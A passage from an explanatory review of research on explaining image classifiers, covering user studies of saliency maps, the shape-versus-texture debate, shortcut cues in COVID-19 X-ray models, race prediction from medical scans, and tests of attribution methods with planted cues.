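| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The fall to 48.9 per cent with SmoothGrad came closest. But with about six people in each row, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the oracle's gains of 8 and 11 points when it was visible during the test may be real.

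More tellingly, people who were shown the oracle still chose the wrong model about a quarter of the time. The oracle resembled the coloured sticker in the earlier dermatologist example, except that nobody had told the participants what the colours meant. They interpreted the colours very differently, and one decided that a model looked for "long horizontal smears". A map can therefore contain the answer and still be hard to use, because people have to work out for themselves what the highlighting means.

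### Describing a model and predicting it

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models. Five of the 12 people with the oracle mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses and trains, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Im and colleagues therefore report that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but this is true only of the oracle on this task. In the blurring task, the main pattern was that blurring did not change the model's answer when it had detected no bus or train. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with four of the 12 with the oracle and three of the 24 with the other maps.

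Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a clearer gap between description and prediction. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could look at 12 similar examples with the network's results, including some of its mistakes. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network layer by layer.

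Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without (P = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14. The maps had a much larger effect on what people wrote about the network. Visible parts such as ears, legs and outline made up 83.9 per cent of the features named by people with maps, compared with 54.6 per cent for people without. Those with maps mentioned general properties such as colour and background less often.

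These figures show that the maps directed people's attention, but not whether people described the network correctly. Alqaraawi and colleagues counted any feature that a map *could* highlight, without testing whether the network relied on it. They also warn that maps might distract people from general properties such as poor contrast, which a map can't show, just as it couldn't show the pink tint in the skin-lesion audit.

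Knowing which features a network uses is not enough to predict its answers. Suppose someone knows that a network responds to a horse's legs and outline. To predict its answer for a horse standing in tall grass, she also needs to know how much the score falls when the legs are hidden and whether the outline can make up for it. An attribution map of one image shows neither. Participants were especially bad at predicting the network's mistakes, and did worse than chance on them. They expected the network to be right on 67 per cent of the photographs, but it was right on 43 per cent.

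People can also predict a model's output without being able to describe its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated classifier would label wavy curves. The classifier based its labels on an added peak or valley, but the rest of the curve contained random bumps of similar size, so people could hardly find the relevant stretch without a heat map. Of the 51 people who received fully correct maps, only 14 could name the rule afterwards. Some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern. Studies therefore need to test separately whether people can describe a model and whether they can predict its output.

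### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The best evidence in favour of attribution maps comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests, so the maps could not give away the answers.

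This precaution matters for scores like SHAP values. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted a model's output from tables of features. When the scores showed direction as well as importance, all the students who saw them added up the bars for each side and chose the side with the larger total. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a baseline, so this method works well even for someone who doesn't know why the model weighs the features as it does.

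Colin and colleagues used three pairs of categories. Their classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second pair was two families of leaves that cannot be told apart by shape, so people had to notice finer details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The third was kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The measure of usefulness, called utility, compares people who trained with explanations, $\psi^{(K)}$, with people who trained without them, $\psi^{(0)}$:

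$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $K$ is the number of images that people have studied. People who saw Grad-CAM maps predicted an average of 82.5 per cent of the classifier's answers for huskies and wolves over the three tests. People without maps predicted 61.6 per cent, which gives Grad-CAM a utility of about 1.34. Another group saw control maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests.

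| Task | No map | Control map | Best attribution method | Methods significantly better than no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | Grad-CAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (gradient) | None |

The control maps did not produce these gains, so on two of the three tasks people learned something from the content of the attribution maps. They then used it on new images without help, as a transfer test requires. Colin and colleagues scored them on matching the classifier's answers, whether or not those answers were correct, so the gains show that they learned about the model.

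The leaf task is the closest test of whether maps can teach people about a subject. Most participants had probably never compared leaf veins, and the maps seem to have drawn their attention to such details. But botanists already describe leaves by their veins and edges, so this is evidence that maps can help beginners learn what experts already know. The advantage also shrank with practice. People who trained with SmoothGrad led the group without maps by about 13 points after five leaves and by about 8 after 15. These figures come from small groups and short tests, but if the trend continued, a specialist who had seen thousands of leaves would gain little.

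### Which tasks benefit from a map

Colin and colleagues looked for a property that separated the useful maps from the useless ones. Faithfulness, measured by removing the highlighted pixels, did not predict usefulness, and the visual complexity of the maps explained little of the difference between tasks. The similarity between the highlighted regions of the two categories was a better predictor. The maps helped less when a program that approximates human judgements of similarity rated those regions as more alike.

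This fits their explanation that maps show where to look but not what to look for. Once a map has shown that the background matters, anyone can tell snow from grass. When a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still has to find a subtle difference between two similar pairs of ears, and the same problem arises with dog breeds. But integrated gradients helped people with the leaves even though the regions it highlighted looked about as alike as those of the two foxes. There were only three tasks, so some other difference between them could also explain the result.

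Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because a map that marks a clear difference is useless to someone who has already seen that difference. The husky maps helped partly because people naturally look at the animal, while the classifier was using other parts of the image. The chick sexer's circles worked for a similar reason, because the bead was hard to find but easy to judge once found.

Baer and colleagues created nearly ideal conditions for a map of this kind, because the relevant stretch of each curve was hard to find but easy to recognise as a peak or a valley. With fully correct maps, people predicted 69 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many people still scored close to chance.

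Baer and colleagues also varied how much the highlighted stretch overlapped with the true one. Participants' accuracy was 62.5 per cent at 85 per cent overlap, 54.4 at 70 per cent and 52.5 at 55 per cent. Below 85 per cent overlap, nobody got more than three-quarters of the labels right. This qualifies Colin and colleagues' finding about faithfulness. Their study measured faithfulness indirectly and compared existing methods, whose maps also differ in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues knew the true location and changed only the map's accuracy, and they found that large errors clearly mattered.

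An expert in the subject is likely to have found the relevant places already, so a map has less to add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they failed to use. It reanalyses two earlier experiments, one of which gave people real or random heat maps to help them detect deception. It estimates that people who made full use of the information in the features could have improved their accuracy by roughly 10 per cent in one experiment and 15 per cent in the other, compared with having the AI's prediction alone.

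## Shape or texture: what image classifiers rely on

Suppose a classifier recognises a cat and a saliency map highlights the animal's whole body. The classifier may have used the cat's outline or the texture of its fur, and the map doesn't show which, because both lie in the same pixels. In a coarse Grad-CAM map, a cell at the edge of an ear covers both outline and fur. A finer map has the same problem, since altering a pixel on that edge alters both. Blanking out the highlighted region doesn't separate them either, because it removes both.

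To separate the effects of shape and texture, researchers have to change one, keep the other as constant as they can, and see how the classifier's output changes.

### What vision researchers had assumed

The common view was that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects, such as cars. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call this the shape hypothesis and quote Kriegeskorte, who wrote in 2015 that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Part of the support for this view came from pictures of what excites units deep inside a network, which often showed parts of objects. These pictures are ambiguous in the same way as a saliency map, because a picture of a wheel shows both its shape and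 its surface.

Some findings already pointed the other way. Networks could still recognise images whose overall shape researchers had scrambled, but they recognised sketches poorly. Brendel and Bethge had built a network that classified photographs using only small squares of the image, without information about how the squares fitted together. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, the right ImageNet label was among its five best guesses 70 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an ordinary network.

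### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflicted. They used 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin. For manufactured objects, the texture photographs showed many objects of the same kind, such as bottles side by side. A style-transfer program then redrew the objects with these textures, producing 1,280 images, including a cat with an elephant's skin. All four networks tested had classified every source photograph correctly.

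Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions said that there was no right answer. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
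| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People mostly identified the image as a cat, while the networks mostly classified it as an elephant. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and choose the texture, their answers still leaned substantially towards shape.

The group then showed that training could reverse the networks' preference. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81 per cent, up from 22. A version trained on both altered and ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, was also better at detecting objects in another image collection, with a standard score of 75.1, up from 70.7.

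This was information about the model that leading researchers had not stated. They had published their expectations before the experiment, which is close to having experts write down their features in advance. The result gave developers a fault to correct, though nobody learned anything about cats from it.

### Three objections to the images

Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged the conclusion. They raise three objections to the experiment:

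1. The textures also carried colour and pieces of shape. In an image of a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of chairs remain visible.
2. The program painted the texture over the background as well as the object. Networks add up evidence from the whole image, so the texture had more area in which to influence them.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

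In one of their original control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and placed them on a white background. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, as the objection about the background would predict, but it did not disappear.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the experiment measured the wrong thing. It tested which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, but a network that follows texture in those cases may still depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. Similarly, someone watching a film in which one friend speaks with another's voice might go by the face, yet still recognise her friends by voice over the telephone.

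### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance by damaging one cue and recording how much accuracy remained. They chose 50 images for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
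- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of each image, for 200 milliseconds, and chose its category from a grid of names without icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. The modern ResNet50 has the same architecture as the standard one, but its training was longer and more varied. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

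| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three-quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. The pattern held for 88 per cent of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which most people would also recognise by their surface.

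The case for shape depends heavily on the 6 by 6 shuffle. Removing global shape lowered the standard network's performance slightly less than removing texture did. Shuffling smaller pieces also destroys the overall arrangement at least as thoroughly as shuffling large ones, so the 28 per cent reflects the loss of both global and local shape.

Shuffling also leaves visible seams. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet50 scored 0.54 with the seams alone and 0.07 with shuffling, so most of the loss came from moving the pieces. With a 4 by 4 grid, the modern ResNet50 scored 0.87 with the seams alone and 0.84 with shuffling, so the seams could account for most of the loss in that case.

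The group ran similar tests on networks trained for other subjects, using five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial or satellite images. Most of the medical networks became much less accurate without colour, and the remote-sensing networks depended more on texture than the others did. Neither result would surprise a specialist much, because colour is an accepted sign in dermatology and in the study of tissue under a microscope, and fields and housing estates look like textures from above.

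Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Shape, texture and colour depend on one another, so no operation can remove one completely without affecting the others. The alterations can hurt a network's performance in ways unrelated to the intended cue. Some also resemble the distortions used in modern training, which may have prepared the newer networks for the test. The human experiment used brief exposures and few categories.

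### Replies in 2026

An equal loss of accuracy means little if one operation did more damage to the image than the other. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements that does not depend on the networks under test. They then computed a ratio $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A high ratio means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage done by an alteration is

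$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

If blurring lowers the ratio from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which reduces texture, with a smooth warping of the image, which disrupts shape without leaving seams. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. The group concludes that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

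Matching the damage is an improvement, but it may not be the only reason for the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, and used a Gaussian blur instead of the edge-preserving filter in Burgert and colleagues' main experiment. The blur also softened outlines, and one of the group's two measures of shape fell to 0.57 of its original value, so lost shape may explain some of the networks' drop in accuracy under blurring.

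Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often cannot recognise the textures in the conflict images. In their survey, participants named the shape correctly in 78 per cent of cases and the texture in 42 per cent. The human preference for shape in the original experiment may therefore come partly from difficulty recognising the textures. When convolutional networks could use all their usual labels, their answers matched the shape in only 4 per cent of cases on average and the texture in 21 per cent. The shape share counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, so a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same share as one that gets 80 and 20.

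Kim and colleagues made a new test that presents shape and texture in separate images. The shape images show white contours on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object. People recognised 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures. On this test, a ResNet-50 had practically no texture preference (0.49), compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But the group had chosen ten categories for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten for their distinctive textures, such as strawberries. When they included less distinctive categories, the results were mixed. The 0.49 therefore applies to a balanced set of objects, and ordinary photographs may not be balanced in that way.

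Figures vary even on the older kind of test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) reports a texture bias of 55 per cent for a baseline ResNet-50, compared with the original figure of 78 per cent.

### Models that learn from captions

Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP had the profile closest to people's in their experiment, and they suggest that learning from captions encourages more human-like vision. The evidence is suggestive at best, because DeiT, a similarly sized network trained on labelled images without captions, kept 73 per cent of its accuracy without local shape, only 3 points less than CLIP.

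Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. All three significantly preferred shape on the new images, but only one did on the conflict images. Three versions of DINOv2, which learns from images alone, also preferred shape, so captions are not necessary for the effect, though they may contribute to it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance during training moved networks markedly from texture towards shape on a small set of conflict images.

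Written words can also compete with what a picture shows. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used the Stroop test from psychology, in which the name of one colour is printed in another. When asked for the ink colour, the models tended to give the written word. A test that compares only shape and texture would not detect this. Most of these experiments also used fairly small image networks, so their results may not apply to the much larger chat models that now answer questions about pictures.

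### What the words refer to

The experiments disagree partly because "shape" and "texture" mean something different in each:

| | Shape | Texture | Result for standard convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | All contours that describe an object's form | A region with the same statistics throughout, which may contain small shapes | Prefer texture |
| Burgert and colleagues | Arrangement and contours, large or small | Repeated patterns and fine surface detail | Rely most on local shape |
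| Kim and colleagues | Structure that does not repeat | A pattern that repeats in patches of different sizes | ResNet-50 has almost no preference |
| Jiang and colleagues | What warping disrupts | What blurring removes | Rely more on texture |

Whether a network appears to rely on shape or texture depends on how a study defines them. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the curve of each bottle's neck as local shape. A network that answers "bottle" because of those curves therefore has a texture bias in the first experiment and relies on shape in the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that Geirhos and colleagues' result may have reflected reliance on local shape. Although the two papers have opposite titles, both are compatible with a network that depends on small-scale structure far more than people do.

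Some findings don't depend on how we define "shape" and "texture". When a picture is cut into 36 pieces and shuffled, a standard ResNet50 keeps 28 per cent of its original accuracy and people keep 76 per cent of theirs. Both research groups found that the same architecture behaves quite differently when trained differently. Developers can use these findings, which no saliency map would have supplied.

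Interventions can miss properties that nobody has named, because someone has to name a property before designing an operation to remove it. Covering one patch at a time doesn't require naming a property, but it can only show that a place in the image mattered. People chose "shape", "texture" and "colour" long before these networks existed, much as the dermatologists' list of signs came before the classifier trained on it. If a network relied on some property that overlaps all three, shuffling, smoothing and greyscale would each lower its accuracy a little, and the results would look like a moderate reliance on shape, texture and colour.

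## Chest X-ray models that use cues radiologists did not suspect

A saliency map does not depend on a list of named properties, so it could in principle reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. In one study of chest X-rays, saliency maps led researchers to printed letters that a COVID-19 detector was using. But in another, networks could identify patients' race from their X-rays, and saliency maps did not show how.

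### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar models to find out what they had learned. (Alex DeGrave later led the audit of skin-lesion classifiers.)

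The positive cases came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negative cases came from a single American hospital's collection of 112,120 X-rays. The models did well on held-out X-rays from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on those from the first two sources, although all the Spanish X-rays came from one region. Simpler models had the same problem. Performance still dropped when Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on them.

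To make heat maps, the group used expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients. It replaces the single baseline with many real X-rays of uninfected patients and averages the results, which avoids the problem of a black baseline. The score of pixel $i$ in X-ray $x$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

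where $x'$ is a randomly chosen reference X-ray and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, which picks a point on the line from $x'$ to $x$. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the reference images and the model's output is sensitive to that difference.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and arrows that appeared only in the images taken from publications. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in these areas, and the group attributes the highlighting there to differences in patient positioning and the direction of the X-rays through the body.

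The group then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed how opaque the lungs were, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the borders. This generator learned from the two sets of images without using the classifier, unlike the one in the skin-lesion audit, so its changes show what a classifier *could* use. The classifier's output reliably changed on the altered images, but the lungs and the markers had often changed together, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

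The group edited one feature at a time to separate the features' effects. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing the odds by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's score more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures are for individual images, but they show how strongly a medically irrelevant detail could affect the model's output.

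A radiologist can dismiss a printed letter as a sign of disease without further experiment. She has learned something about the model that she may not have guessed, although DeGrave and colleagues note that an earlier study had already found that models could learn to detect pneumonia from text on X-rays.

The Spanish X-rays had already revealed that the models were unreliable, but the maps were still useful because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in images from new hospitals, and the difference in positioning occurred in both collections. A model that relied on such cues could do well on outside data for the wrong reasons. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and that hospitals should require explanations before using such models.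 Here, the maps helped the researchers decide what to test, but they needed the edited images to establish what the models used.

### Race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict the race that patients had reported. The group treats race as a social, political and legal category, and stresses that it is often wrongly equated with genetic ancestry. The networks did well on several kinds of scan:

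| Images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the training collection | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other collections | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans from the training collection | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans from other collections | 0.87–0.90 |
| X-rays of the neck | 0.91 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

Radiologists widely believe that this task is almost impossible for people. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that "radiologists cannot detect self-reported race from a chest X-ray". The paper lists no experiment in which radiologists tried, so the claim rests on professional experience. Even so, nobody had a list of visual signs of race to compare with the networks' heat maps.

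Five radiologists reviewed Grad-CAM heat maps for each type of scan, and no region consistently explained the predictions, according to *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study. The published paper calls the maps "non-contributory". When the group covered the highlighted regions, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above in the published paper, compared with above 0.86 in the preprint. The drop does not show that the maps had found the signal, because a network trained on whole X-rays may do worse whenever a large block is missing.

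Gichoya and colleagues then damaged the images in various ways to see when the signal would disappear:

- They removed fine detail with a low-pass filter. Performance dropped markedly only once the images were visibly very degraded.
- They removed the broad shapes with a high-pass filter. The networks still did well on images that the radiologists in the group could not recognise as X-rays.
- They lowered the resolution. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 by 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4.
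- They added noise, which left an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, or blurred the images, which left 0.64 to 0.72.

They also divided each X-ray into nine equal patches. For telling white patients from others, the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 after any one patch was deleted. Networks trained on a single patch reached 0.87 or 0.88 with patches from the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 with the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 with the bottom row.

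For the filter and patch tests, the group trained new networks on the altered images. The results show the information is available in many forms, but not which form the original network used. A network trained on complete X-rays could rely entirely on broad shapes, even though another network can work from fine detail alone.

### Explanations that the tests ruled out

The obvious suspicion is that the networks recognised something else that differs between groups of patients, such as body size or disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested how well such information predicts race without an image:

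| Information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and the networks that saw X-rays scored above 0.95, so even the combined information accounts for at most a third of the difference. Bone density was another possible cue, because it differs on average between Black and white patients. When the group clipped the brightest pixels, where bone appears, the AUROC for Black patients was still about 0.95, though they acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible. The result also held for networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment.

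However, the AUROC fell from about 0.97 to 0.75 when the group trained a network on data with an equal distribution of disease. That is a loss of nearly half the original margin over chance (0.5). Disease probably doesn't explain all of this loss, because networks also recognised race in patients with no recorded finding, with an AUROC of about 0.95 for Black patients. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the network may have had less to learn from.

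Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the signal to any part of the image, level of detail or known difference between patients. They leave open the possibility that the networks may have combined many weak cues. It is therefore unclear whether the networks detected differences in people's bodies, in their health and living conditions, or in how staff take and process their X-rays.

Radiologists learned that X-rays contain information about a patient's race from the accuracy of the models' predictions, not from an attribution. If a diagnostic model made more mistakes for Black patients because it recognised their race, a radiologist looking at the same images could not see this happening. The researchers recommend comparing models' performance across racial groups, which does not require finding the cue.

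### Later attempts to find the signal

Known differences between patients explain more of a network's ability to predict race in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not carry over well. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting known confounders and using those to predict race, since the confounders differ on average between racial groups in large samples. This may not be true of chest X-rays, where predictions of race carried over to other hospitals.

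*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Vital signs contain no picture of the body, so a model can make this prediction without finding a visible racial trait. Differences in health, treatment or measurement could be enough.

Developers may be able to weaken the signal without identifying it. *Drop the shortcuts* describes a way of altering chest X-rays and brain scans during training and testing to disguise demographic information, and reports that this made race harder to detect and improved fairness. Gichoya and colleagues had thought such technical fixes were unlikely to succeed. But disguising the signal doesn't show radiologists what it is. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, which uses altered images to look for hidden biases, still describes the exact mechanism as unclear.

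### Planting a cue and looking for it

Nobody knows what the correct heat map for race looks like, so the failure might be due to Grad-CAM or to the nature of the signal. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a cue themselves and checking whether attribution methods highlight it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested attribution maps on networks trained with photographs of similar-looking birds. They labelled the photographs positive or negative at random, so that nothing about the birds could predict the labels. Then they altered part of every positive photograph by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95 per cent, and the group tested the maps on those.

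The random labels matter because a network may not use a planted cue. In an earlier, similar test, the background of each photograph predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird, and the experimenters assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could also classify the photographs well using the animal alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been right.

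Their measure is the share of the total score that falls inside the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100 per cent. A random map would score about the same as the region's share of the image, so if the region covers 40 per cent of the photograph, the random baseline is 40 per cent. SHAP did best of the five methods, with 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. That is a little under half of the way from random to perfect. None of the others (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME) consistently came close to 100 per cent either.

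The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, even though its absence was just as informative to the network, because every photograph without one belonged to the negative class. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more of the score. This makes it less useful for finding hidden shortcuts, since people would have noticed a large watermark anyway.

A similar test with beer reviews gave a result even closer to the random baseline. The only clue to the label was whether the review used "the" or "a". Some researchers read a network's attention weights as attributions. In this test, these words made up 7.9 per cent of the text and received 8.6 per cent of the total attention weight.

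### When nobody says what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether a developer would notice a shortcut without knowing what it was. They planted three cues (a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They called a model faulty if adding a cue to images from other classes made it predict the class associated with the cue more than 85 per cent of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

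An ideal map of a faulty model would mark the planted cue and nothing else. The group compared real maps with this ideal using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They also did this for sound models, which ignored the tag even though it was in the picture. The results for the tag were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
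|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, faulty model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, sound model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, faulty model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, sound model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag in both faulty and sound models. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map of a faulty model. *Feature salience* found the same problem with watermarks. A hot spot on a laterality marker is therefore weak evidence that a COVID-19 model uses the marker, and confirming it required swapping markers between X-rays.

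All the methods performed poorly with the blurred background. They were also of little help when the group looked only at images without the planted cue, as a developer might if she did not know which images to examine. For three of the four methods, the faulty and sound models' maps of such images differed considerably, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 in the tag experiments. But a developer usually has no sound copy of her model for comparison, and she could not learn what was wrong from a difference between two maps.

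In the group's user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants not warned about shortcuts, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Sound models received a median of 4 with or without the maps. The maps seem to have made people slightly warier of the faulty models, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the group concludes that the explanations did not lead any participant to reject a faulty model conclusively. Even among participants who had been warned, the median rating with SmoothGrad maps was no lower than 3.

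*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But a method could score well by separating faulty models from sound ones without enabling a person to name the fault.

### Marks, blurs and brightness

A heat map can reveal a separate object, such as a printed letter, but not a property of the whole image. The COVID-19 and race studies fit this pattern, as does the pink tint in the skin-lesion audit.

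There is a good mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are slightly brighter than another's, and a classifier's score is just the average brightness of all $d$ pixels:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i$$

The gradient is $1/d$ for every pixel, so a gradient map is flat. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives pixel $i$ a score of $x_i/d$, so the map is a faint copy of the X-ray. Both maps are correct by their definitions. But ribs and spine are bright in an X-ray, so a radiologist who saw the integrated-gradients map could easily conclude that the classifier relied on bones.

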